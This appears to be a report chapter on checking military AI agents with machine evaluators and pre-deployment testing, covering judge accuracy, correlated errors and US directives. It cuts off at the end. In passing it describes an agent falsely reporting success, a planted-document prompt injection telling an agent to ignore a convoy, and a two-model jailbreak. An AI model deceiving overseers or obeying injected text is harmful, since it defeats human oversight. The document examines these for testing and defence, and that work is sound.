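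## Can one AI system check another?

Designers could also have a second AI system look for that disagreement by comparing the first system's report with the radar data and warning the officer if the two didn't match. A headquarters that receives 1,000 targeting recommendations a day has another reason to want machine checks, because giving each one a 20-minute human review would take about 42 people. But a second system can only catch errors that it doesn't share with the first, and AI systems share a lot of errors.

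### How a machine evaluator works

A machine evaluator checks something against a standard and returns a result. It may check a single output, such as a strike plan, or a *trajectory*, the record of the steps an agent took, including the sources it opened and the tools it used. A plan can look sensible even though the agent never opened the evacuation report, and only the trajectory would show that. The standard may be a fixed rule or a *rubric*, a set of requirements in ordinary language. The result may be a score, a yes or no, or a refusal that stops the action.

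Fixed rules suit requirements that someone can state exactly. The rule suggested for the bridge requires reports on nearby houses to be less than a day old. Ordinary software could enforce it by comparing two dates and a distance, and would always give the same answer for the same data. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that apply such rules when a model's output becomes a command to another program, so that a forbidden action never runs. They add that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than the properties engineers can prove. Somebody has to turn "don't endanger the villagers" into dates and distances, and the software can still approve a plan it should reject if a clerk has typed the wrong date.

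A second model can apply requirements that are hard to write as rules, such as "the plan must explain why it treats the village as empty". Researchers call a language model in this role a *judge*. It is more flexible than a rule but less predictable. A panel combines verdicts from several models, or several verdicts from one model, usually by majority vote.

### How accurate are the judges?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 AI judges with those of human experts on 1,302 attempts by AI agents to do tasks on websites, such as shopping or updating a work schedule. No judge had a precision above 70 percent, which means that at least 30 percent of the attempts each judge marked as successful had failed, according to the experts.

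The fixed rules that usually score these tasks had higher precision, at 83.8 percent, but they recognised only 55.9 percent of the real successes. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing the right answer. In a headquarters, rules this rigid would hold up many sound plans, and staff would probably get used to overriding the rules.

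Some of the judges' mistakes came from relying on the agent's own account. In one task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and marked the task as a success. Judges also struggled to identify harmful side effects. One version of a small judge flagged 71 percent of the runs that had such effects, but only about 7 percent of its warnings were correct.

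Those judges used models from early 2025, and newer ones do much better, though on different tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no questions about whether a long AI output met a requirement. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on requirements that the output met and on those it didn't. On research reports, the best judge scored 94.7 percent and human annotators averaged 94.5 percent. On coding agents, the best judge scored 89.4 percent and human annotators averaged 90.5 percent.

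*Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values that agents act on, also supports the use of AI judges. It compared a judge with three psychologists on 1,080 rubric items, and the judge's scores matched the psychologists' exactly on 91.8 percent of them. When they disagreed, the judge had most often given full marks where the psychologists gave half.

The best judges can now apply a clear requirement about as well as a trained person can. But Peng and colleagues reasonably removed requirements that were ambiguous or depended on information outside the record, since nobody could have labelled the answers reliably. Their test therefore has no equivalent of the question "is the evacuation report true?". Every model they tested also lost accuracy, often ten points or more, when given four or five questions about a coding agent in a single request. An evaluator that checks a plan against a long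 list in one pass may therefore fall well short of its published score.

### Verdicts that depend on wording

An AI judge should reach the same verdict if somebody rewords the rubric without changing its meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this with four small, cheap models of the kind developers use for routine safety checks. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite meant the same as the original. Models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt, so the researchers measured this variation separately and subtracted it.

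Restructuring the sentences of a policy changed 10.4 percent of one model's verdicts. For the other three, moving the exceptions to a section at the front was the most disruptive rewrite, changing up to 9.1 percent. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent, depending on the model. Some changes are understandable in borderline cases, but between 18 and 43 percent of all the changes happened when the case was clear and the new wording was equivalent.

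A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more consistent. Rewording the policy changed its verdicts no more often than repeating the same prompt did. Even so, its verdicts differed in about 6 percent of pairs of identical runs, and 31 percent of its verdict changes were on clear cases with equivalent wording.

Judges can also fail to change their verdicts when the meaning of the criteria does change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations, so the judge should have reversed every verdict. It reversed only 16.8 percent of its verdicts on one model's answers and 32.2 percent on another's. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some of them may have been faulty. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested were more responsive, changing between 32 and 71 percent of their verdicts when the policy became more lenient, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe".

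An officer in a headquarters who tidies up the rules in an evaluator's rubric could unintentionally change which plans pass. An evaluator's verdict can also be manipulated, so an evaluator that did well in a friendly test may do worse against an enemy.

### The chance that both are wrong

To judge how much protection an evaluator gives, a commander needs to know how often it is wrong when the decision agent is also wrong, which even a reliable accuracy figure doesn't show.

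Let *p* be the share of cases that the agent gets wrong, and *q* the share that the evaluator gets wrong. Let X equal 1 when the agent is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let Y do the same for the evaluator. The product XY equals 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the chance that both err. The covariance of X and Y is that average minus *pq*. Their correlation, *r*, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which are √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Rearranging gives:

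**Chance that both err = pq + r√( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) )**

Suppose the agent is wrong 5 percent of the time and the evaluator 10 percent. If their errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and both are wrong in 0.5 percent of cases. If *r* is 0.3, the second term adds about 2 percentage points, so both are wrong in about 2.5 percent of cases, five times as many.

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An error by the evaluator either lets a wrong recommendation through or raises a false alarm about a sound one.

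| Correlation of errors (r) | Chance that both err | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong recommendations passed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 45 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 38 | 12 | 88 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The evaluator is 90 percent accurate in all four rows, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the same accuracy for each. But the evaluator catches nine in ten of the agent's errors in the first row and none in the last.

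### How similar are the errors of different models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

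These percentages only cover cases in which both models failed, so they aren't values of *r*. But they show that models often fail in the same way, which makes a wrong answer look as if a second source has confirmed it.

Similar errors also affect the scores that judges give. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of other models. The more a model's answers and mistakes resembled the judge's own, the higher its score tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models deserve better marks, which explains part of this, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's large Qwen models marked a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67 percent correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model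 did better, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent.

Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this still holds for the newest models, upgrading the agent and the evaluator could reduce each one's errors but also make the evaluator less independent.

Peng and colleagues provide some evidence against this worry. The errors of three leading judges overlapped by 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding agents, which they call surprisingly low. If "overlap" means the errors two judges share as a proportion of all the errors either makes, two unrelated judges that were each wrong 7 percent of the time, roughly the average for these three, would overlap by about 4 percent. An overlap of 16 percent would then imply that *r* is about 0.2 and that the judges share about four times as many errors as unrelated judges would. A second judge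 from another company would still help a good deal, but less than multiplying the two error rates suggests.

### Panels of models

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could tell which one without an answer key.

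Sometimes every model on a panel is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. The models were older than today's, and 160 is a small share, but if a panel agreed on the same wrong answer, a headquarters would have no warning.

Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of asking one judge several times came within three to five votes. Repetition averages out random variation, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

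A headquarters could instead send a recommendation to a person whenever any member of the panel objects. This would catch more errors than a majority vote but also raise more false alarms. If five judges each wrongly flagged 8 percent of sound recommendations, and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 34 percent.

### Two readers of one false record

An agent and its evaluator may make the same errors for several reasons. They may run on the same model, or on different models that learned from much the same data. The same supplier may have built both and tested them on the same cases. They may also share an objective. If the developers rewarded both for finding targets quickly, neither may give much weight to reasons to wait. Finally, both may rely on the same intelligence feed, in which case even two completely different models can make the same errors.

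Suppose that 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations come from false records and the other 30 from the agent's mistakes in reasoning. An evaluator that reads the same records and catches nine in ten of the reasoning mistakes will pass 23 wrong recommendations: 3 with reasoning mistakes and all 20 based on false records. A second evaluator of the same quality, with unrelated reasoning errors, would reduce the total to just over 20, but even a hundred more reading the same records would not get it below 20. In Minab, where an outdated record described a school as part of a military base, a second model with only that record could have confirmed that the target matched the record.

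The evaluator's approval can also make a false record harder to question. Richard and colleagues note that in a chain of agents, an error can gain authority from each agent that passes it on. An officer who sees that one system proposed a target and another approved it may reasonably think that two sources agree when there is only one.

### "The system that grades its own picture"

Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agentic system maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships. The system combines data from ship radar, surveillance aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports. It also identifies gaps in the picture and decides which of these sources to query to fill them. The completeness of the picture therefore depends partly on the system's own judgement of what is missing.

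This makes the system hard to test. If testers change the weather in a simulation, the system may also query different sources. If its performance then drops, the testers can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sources caused the drop.

Suppose the system wrongly concludes that it has good coverage of a strait, and so doesn't query the aircraft overhead. A small boat crosses the strait without appearing in the picture. A machine evaluator then checks whether the system has filled every gap on its list, and gives it a full score because the strait was never on the list. An evaluator that read the whole trajectory might notice that the system hadn't used the aircraft. But the evaluator would need some reason to treat this as a mistake, because a good system also doesn't query most sources most of the time.

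The evaluator could do much more if it could query the aircraft directly. Each hour, it might pick a few areas at random, obtain data on them that the system had not requested, and compare the data with the system's picture. Richard and colleagues report that AI judges that gather their own evidence have been nearly as reliable as humans on software tasks. At sea, these checks would compete with other uses of the aircraft, and commanders might have to accept a slightly slower picture to get some idea of how complete it is.

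### When machine checks add real protection

Machine evaluators are faster than human reviewers and don't get tired. They can check the date on every source in every plan, which a staff officer working at 03:20 will not do. But Richard and colleagues consider such evaluators better suited to exploration and triage (sorting cases by urgency) than to certifying that a system is fit for use.

In the earlier table, if the two systems' errors are unrelated, the evaluator flags 140 of the 1,000 recommendations, including 45 of the 50 wrong ones. With this triage, people could spend 20 minutes on each flagged recommendation and finish in about 47 hours, instead of the 333 hours needed for all 1,000. About a third of the recommendations they reviewed would be wrong, so they would also be less likely to get bored. But if *r* is 0.3, the evaluator flags only 100 recommendations, and 25 of the 50 wrong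 ones are among the 900 that nobody examines.

Staff would therefore have to keep checking some of the recommendations that the evaluator passes. Checking a random sample of 50 a day would take about 17 hours. If 25 of the 900 were wrong, the sample would contain one or two wrong recommendations a day. Within a few weeks, that would be enough to show that the evaluator was missing many errors, provided the reviewers had sources good enough to recognise them.

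The evaluator adds real protection only if it has at least one relevant source that the agent neither chose nor supplied. This matters more than using a different model, though a different model from a different supplier should help with reasoning errors. A simple fixed rule may be a better check on a large model than a second large model, because rules and large models fail in different ways.

Testers also need to measure the pair together. They can collect cases that the agent got wrong in exercises, run the evaluator on them, and count how many it catches. This measures the protection directly, without an estimate of *r*. Testers would need to repeat the test whenever somebody changed either model or the wording of the rubric. The studies of judges described here used websites, research reports, code and medical conversations, so their accuracy figures can't replace this test.

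Finally, a warning has to reach someone who can delay the action and has time to look into it. Commanders also have to resist reviewing a recommendation less carefully because the evaluator passed it. If they cut the time for human review because a machine now checks every recommendation, the headquarters could end up with more errors overall, even if the evaluator catches some.

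## What can testing before use establish?

Testers try a system on cases with known answers before a headquarters uses it, and their results help the fielding authority decide whether the headquarters should have it. Reviewers and machine evaluators check individual recommendations once the system is in use. In August 2026, two months after the Pentagon promised rigorous testing of Agent Network, Richard and colleagues published a study of how much test results can prove about agentic systems.

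The researchers screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice if the document gave enough detail to tell what testers examine, at what stage, and against what standard. They then identified the assumptions about the system under test that each practice relies on. They also interviewed about a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy, whom they found through personal contacts.

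The study included no experiments on an agentic system. Most of the literature it used is older than such systems, so it's not very surprising that the methods fit agents badly. Secret programmes may have solved some of the problems, and formal documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. The study therefore covers documented methods and doesn't evaluate any particular system.

### The assurance case

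Suppose an army wants to use a system to find missile launchers in open desert by day. Engineers would set out the reasons for trusting it in an *assurance case*. The *claim* might be that the system mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 civilian trucks for launchers. The *evidence* might be a test with 300 civilian trucks in which it made no such mistakes. The *argument* is the reason to expect the test results to hold for the trucks it will meet in war. For example, the testers may have filmed the trucks from the right height and in similar light, and tested the same version of the software that the army will use, and the enemy may not have started disguising launchers as water tankers.

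Richard and colleagues conclude that for agentic systems, the weak part is the argument linking the evidence to the claims. Testers can write a sensible claim and collect plenty of good data, but the data describe one configuration under particular conditions, and the system in the field may no longer match it. They warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument "create the appearance of assurance". A fielding authority can easily miss the problem because a long test report looks much the same with or without a good argument.

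Official definitions of testing depend on the same argument. *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance that the UK Ministry of Defence updated in January 2026, says the ministry tests equipment to show how it performs under "operationally-representative conditions". Testers have a fair idea of what those conditions are for a tank, but the conditions for an agent that picks its own sources depend partly on what the agent does.

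### Eight assumptions

Richard and colleagues found eight assumptions behind established testing and think agentic systems weaken all of them. Three are about whether testers can specify the system in advance.

Testers can't try every case, so they usually sort cases into classes that the system should handle alike and try a few from each. This works only if they can describe the system's possible *behaviour* well enough to sort it. In one of the study's examples, a system reassigns units during a battle. It moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also moves the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, which leaves the attackers exposed. Both are reassignments of a single unit, so a tester might put them in the same class, try the harmless one and never test the other.

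Testers also expect to know the *inputs*, but an agent that searches for information determines some of its inputs while it runs, as the maritime system did when it chose which ships and aircraft to query. An enemy could exploit this by planting a sentence in a document the agent might find, telling it to ignore a convoy, because a language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction. A filter that checks only the document's format would let the sentence through.

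The connections between systems may also change. When an ally's system joins a coalition network, it brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of approval. The testers' list of connected systems is then out of date, and so is the boundary that determined what each country was answerable for.

Three more assumptions are about stability. When testers *repeat a trial*, they assume that each run is a fresh sample of the same process. But each step an agent takes affects the next, so a small early difference can grow. Two staffs could give a planning system the same problem and get different plans without either staff making a mistake. Judging each plan on its merits wouldn't show how widely the system's plans vary.

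Testers also assume that their evidence stays current until somebody declares a change. Suppose a naval officer comes on watch and inherits the system's picture of the sea, which mixes sensor observations with inferences the system made during earlier watches. The officer can't tell them apart. Those inferences affect what the system does next, although they weren't in its memory when testers examined it. Because nobody has installed a new version, nothing triggers a retest. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the system that the testers approved, but it would also remove the memory between watches that the navy wanted.

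The system's *objective* may also shift. Suppose a system that coordinates several levels of command gives one brigade's fuel to another. It may have responded correctly to new intelligence, or it may have misunderstood what the commander wants. The order looks the same in both cases, and lower headquarters will rearrange their units to fit it.

Another assumption is that *testing the parts shows how the whole system will behave*. A planning system might give supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three disagree about where friendly forces will be and when. Testers can't find this fault by checking each agent separately, because it appears only when another agent combines the plans. Staff officers might have noticed it while comparing notes, but the software now does that work.

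A system can also be unsafe even if each of its components is safe on its own. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3 percent of the time, but succeeded 43 percent of the time by combining them. Those models were not part of a command system, but the result is a good reason to attack the complete system in tests as well as its components.

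Finally, testers assume that *a person can supervise* the system. If software proposes a new assignment whenever a unit's status changes, heavier fighting produces more proposals and leaves the officer less time for each one. Richard and colleagues don't assess how testers could show that supervision works. That would require a measured baseline for the system and experiments on people, and their review didn't cover such experiments. They write that until there are criteria for effective supervision, the promise of human oversight rests on the presence of an operator. Exercises with planted errors could supply some of the missing evidence.

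Human staffs break most of these assumptions too. Officers remember things, improvise, misread orders and give different answers to the same question, yet armed forces still judge a headquarters by watching it in an exercise. Exercises are probably a better model for testing agents than the laboratory trials that suit a radar. But commanders have long experience of how tired or inexperienced officers go wrong, and nobody has that experience of an agent released last month. A bad update can also introduce the same fault in every headquarters on the same day, while officers rarely all start making the same mistake at once.

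### What official testers had already conceded

US test officials accepted part of this diagnosis before the study appeared. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in the input. It also warns that engineers change these systems so often that testers struggle to generalise from any one test.

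The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect from that December, sets procedures for testing AI in realistic operational conditions. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward) and generative AI (the technology behind language-model agents) until test procedures for them mature, and leaves the problems specific to testing generative AI to a later edition. The official methods were therefore most developed for software such as image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, and least developed for the kind of agent the Pentagon announced 18 months later.

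The manual does contain a useful safeguard. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that shares no cases with the training data, includes unfamiliar conditions, and stays hidden from the developers so they can't tune a model to pass. This helps less with an agent that fetches its own material, because testers can hide their scenarios but can't decide in advance everything the agent will read.

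### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues find that the documented methods can't support a broad claim about how an agentic system as a whole will behave. They think testers could support ten narrower claims if newer methods mature. Many of those newer methods come from recent papers, and nobody has tried them in military command.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
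| The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared range of conditions | War is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when its result looks acceptable | A review of each step the agent took | Labelling steps is costly, and open-ended reasoning has no answer key |
| Exact rules stop dangerous actions | Tests or proofs that a checker applies the rules before each action | Many military aims are too vague to turn into rules |
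| Testers can tell a real change from ordinary variation | Many runs of the same task from the same starting memory | A good average can hide erratic results on some tasks |
| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays, and runs with one memory altered | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything they affect in time | Trials that correct a fact and follow its consequences | Harm may come before the last copy changes |
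| The team of agents performs as tests of its members suggested | The same scenarios with the agents arranged in different ways | The number of arrangements grows very quickly |
| Testers can observe and probe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard formats for handing over tasks are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin | Known faults, followed from agent to agent | A message can be correct in form and wrong in substance |
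| Testers can detect new behaviour that arises from the group | Monitoring during tests and in service | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

Self-driving cars offer a model for testing a system in a stated role and setting. Their makers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then sample test scenarios from that range. Testers can then say how much of the declared range they have covered, though not what share of all possible situations. An army could do the same for a system restricted to open desert, by day, with no buildings within two kilometres. However, an enemy, unlike bad weather, will deliberately look for the edge of the declared range.

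Corrections are hard to test because other agents may have already acted on the outdated information. In the bridge case, suppose an officer tells the agent that the village is no longer empty. By then the agent may have included the old belief in a summary, sent the summary to two other agents, and received plans based on it. Testers could give the agent a false belief, correct it, and measure how long it takes for every plan based on that belief to change. If it takes 40 minutes and the aircraft need approval in 20, the officer's correction will come too late to protect the villagers.

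To find out why an agent changed its behaviour, testers can copy it, alter one item in its memory and run it again. They first need to know how much its choices vary between runs when nothing is altered. If the copy chooses a different road more often than that variation would explain, the altered item made a difference. According to one analysis that Richard and colleagues cite, the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. An army that compared several designs using a few runs of each might therefore pick one that did best by chance.

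### Three thousand clean trials

Even a narrow claim can need a lot of evidence. Suppose testers want to show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, testers can rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the solution of:

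**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The earlier figure for a random sample of 300 strikes comes from the same rule. Establishing a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Good systems will often miss that target. One that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers who want to allow for one failure need about 4,700 trials, and they should choose that number beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes them unreliable. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a headquarters that receives 1,000 recommendations a day would get about one wrong recommendation a day.

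The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. With agentic systems, both assumptions are doubtful.

Testers may not have 3,000 different scenarios. If they run 100 scenarios 30 times each, a system that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again, so the later runs add less information. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is:

**Effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

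Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same scenario. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide as much information as about 194 independent trials. If no run failed, testers could then conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 percent, which is 15 times the limit they wanted to prove.

If testers wipe the agent's *memory* after every trial, the trials are more nearly independent, but they test an agent with an empty memory, whereas the headquarters will use one with weeks of experience. If testers leave the memory in place, one false belief from the tenth trial could affect the 2,990 that follow. Testers could instead start many copies of the agent with different realistic memories, but somebody would have to create those memories and show that they resemble the ones an agent acquires in service.

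Testers may have to start the count again when a model is updated. The 3,000 trials were run on the old model, and testers can't know how many of the results still apply to the new one without repeating some of the same cases. Finishing 3,000 trials within the Secretary of War's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models would mean running 100 a day, with no time left to analyse the results or fix the problems found.

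*Linked steps* cause problems when testers count single steps instead of whole tasks. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that an agent gets a single step wrong less than once in 1,000 times. At that limit, the chance of at least one mistake in a 50-step plan is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. That calculation treats the steps as independent, but in a real plan, a mistake in step 5 changes what the agent reads and does in the next 45. The agent may correct the mistake or make things worse, and testers can find out which only by running whole plans. Richard and colleagues point out that when errors depend on one another, the usual formulas can understate the uncertainty.

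An enemy who learns what confuses the system can produce that situation repeatedly. A failure that happened once in 3,000 trials might then happen every night. No number of ordinary trials protects against this, so testers also need people who deliberately try to make the system fail.

### When test evidence expires

If a system can change in service without anyone changing its software, its test results need an expiry condition, such as a date, a new model, a new data source, or a measured change in behaviour. Richard and colleagues propose that the people who field such a system define what would make the evidence no longer valid and name someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

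Other industries have workable ways to manage safety checks after a system is first approved. Operators of nuclear power stations carry out periodic safety reviews even when nothing has gone wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get a limited range of future changes approved in advance. An army could similarly agree beforehand that a new map layer requires a short retest and a new model requires the full set of trials, so that staff would not have to argue about retesting during a battle.

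Testers could also keep a frozen copy of the system as they tested it, feed it a sample of the live inputs, and compare its answers with the fielded system's. If the copy would have queried the aircraft over the strait and the fielded system didn't, something in the fielded system's accumulated memory has probably changed its behaviour. The comparison can't show which is right, because the fielded system may have learned something useful.

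A headquarters can monitor results as well as behaviour. Suppose a system's failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and reviewers with good sources check a random 50 of its 1,000 recommendations each day. If they order a retest whenever they find two failures in a week, they have about an 86 percent chance of noticing the change in the first week. They will also order an unnecessary retest in about 5 percent of normal weeks. But the system will have produced about 70 wrong recommendations by the end of that first week. A slow decline is harder to notice, especially if the monitoring software keeps adjusting its baseline to recent behaviour. For this reason, Richard and colleagues recommend pairing such a monitor with a fixed reference.

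*Staged fielding* limits harm while evidence builds up. At first, a system might work beside a human staff, with nobody acting on its recommendations. A busy headquarters could collect 3,000 recommendations in three days, but reviewers would need about 1,000 hours to check them at 20 minutes each. Because the weather and the enemy would be the same throughout, the recommendations would also provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. If the results were good, the headquarters could use the system for supply routes, and later for targets far from any building. Each stage would need its own evidence, since good results with supply routes would be weak evidence of how the system would perform with targets.

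The Department of Defense manual now requires operational testing to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue once the system is in use. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), staff who support the Pentagon's developmental test office, urge the Department in their slides *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* to stop thinking of testing as a single event. But monitoring methods lag behind this guidance. Richard and colleagues report that current methods detect changes in the data a system receives better than changes in how an agent behaves.

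Testing in service can also become an excuse for doing too little beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, argues that armed forces must not improve a system by trying it out on real people instead of first establishing how it behaves. It adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system for use in another. The argument against trials on people is compatible with staged fielding if the early stages can't hurt anyone, but it is a strong objection to fielding a targeting system first and measuring its errors from the strikes.

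### Is there time for all this?

Defence officials can reply that there is no time for 3,000 trials during a war. Andrew Caldwell, head of research, development, and test and evaluation at the UK Ministry of Defence, told a workshop at the defence trade show DSEI that the war in Ukraine might leave "weeks or months" to bring a technology into service. The Secretary of War's memorandum goes further and treats slowness as the greater risk.

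This argument is partly right. Soldiers and civilians may die during a delay, and by the time testing ends, the enemy may have changed tactics so much that the results no longer apply. The staff who would do the work without the system also make mistakes. If overworked analysts misidentify 5 percent of targets, a system that has completed 300 relevant trials without a mistake may already be the better choice. Demanding the same proof for every use would keep some helpful software from people who need it.

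But urgency is no substitute for evidence that a system works. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the growing pace of war makes rigorous ways of assuring these systems more important. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force that chooses a faster method of attack can't then use the lack of time to excuse the precautions it skipped. The enemy sets the deadline for a crew facing an incoming missile, but a staff preparing a list of fixed targets for its own side's campaign usually has more say over the date.

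The best reply to the argument from urgency is to limit a system to the roles and settings in which testers have shown it works. After 300 trials without an error with trucks in open desert by day, a fielding authority could approve the system for that job within weeks. It would not approve it for use in villages or at night until testers had covered those conditions. Commanders would get something useful quickly, and each new set of trials would extend its permitted uses. Human Rights Watch wants a stricter rule, a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. A moratorium would be easier to police than a long list of permitted conditions, but it would also rule out uses supported by good evidence.

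Limited use works only if the limits hold. Maven is already used for far more than its original purpose, labelling drone video. Under pressure, a commander with a tool that works in the desert will want to try it in the next town. Software can enforce some limits, such as not ranking targets near buildings, but it relies on a map that may be out of date. If a commander has to go beyond the limits in an emergency, the staff can at least record who decided, what evidence was missing, and when the exception ends. If the launchers move from the desert into a village, the headquarters needs people who can still plan without the system.

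## Who is required to check these systems today?

If a fielding authority approves a system only for open desert, someone needs to check that staff use it only there. Whether anyone must do this check depends heavily on whether the system counts as a weapon. Armed forces wrote most of their rules for equipment that fires or explodes, and decision-support software does neither.

### Does the American directive cover software that only recommends?

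The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires two rounds of senior approval for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman must all approve it. If engineers later change the algorithms so much that the weapon is no longer what these officials approved, it needs a new review. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

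However, the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and lawyers could disagree about whether that excludes Maven. Under the directive's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find possible targets and point them out to the operator. Maven and the missiles it matches with targets could count as one weapon system of this kind. It could also be argued that Maven is a separate tool, like a map, because it serves many weapons and is part of none of them.

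If Maven counts as part of a weapon, the Pentagon has to test it rigorously in realistic conditions and use data sources that the relevant staff can audit. An audit of the data might have helped at Minab, where the fault was an old record. But semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so the three officials still wouldn't have to approve Maven. If Maven isn't part of a weapon, the directive doesn't apply to it. The same would be true of a machine evaluator that checks Maven's recommendations.

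CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". This would cover a future Agent Network that sent drones to attack on its own, but not the network as the Pentagon now describes it, because a person approves each strike. CSIS also suggests extending the directive to any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover decision-support software, but it might also cover a program that allocates fuel among brigades.

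Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a smaller change, which is for the Pentagon to tighten its existing definitions. It argues that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons. Clearer definitions would help officials apply the directive, but they wouldn't require anyone to check software that falls outside it.

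The Pentagon has had an opportunity to settle the matter, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War on 5 June 2026 to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. The January 2023 version still appears to be the latest one public.

The memorandum applies to AI across national security, whether or not it is in a weapon. It requires systems to be controllable, and defines this as the ability to monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. It also gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which may stay secret. But its accountability section deals with censorship, surveillance and the rights of American citizens, and doesn't mention foreign civilians living near a target.

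Targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to strike, applies however lawyers classify the software. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and the public can read only the 2018 edition. The new text describes a possible future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is compatible with the doctrine because the official was describing the present.

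### The test office

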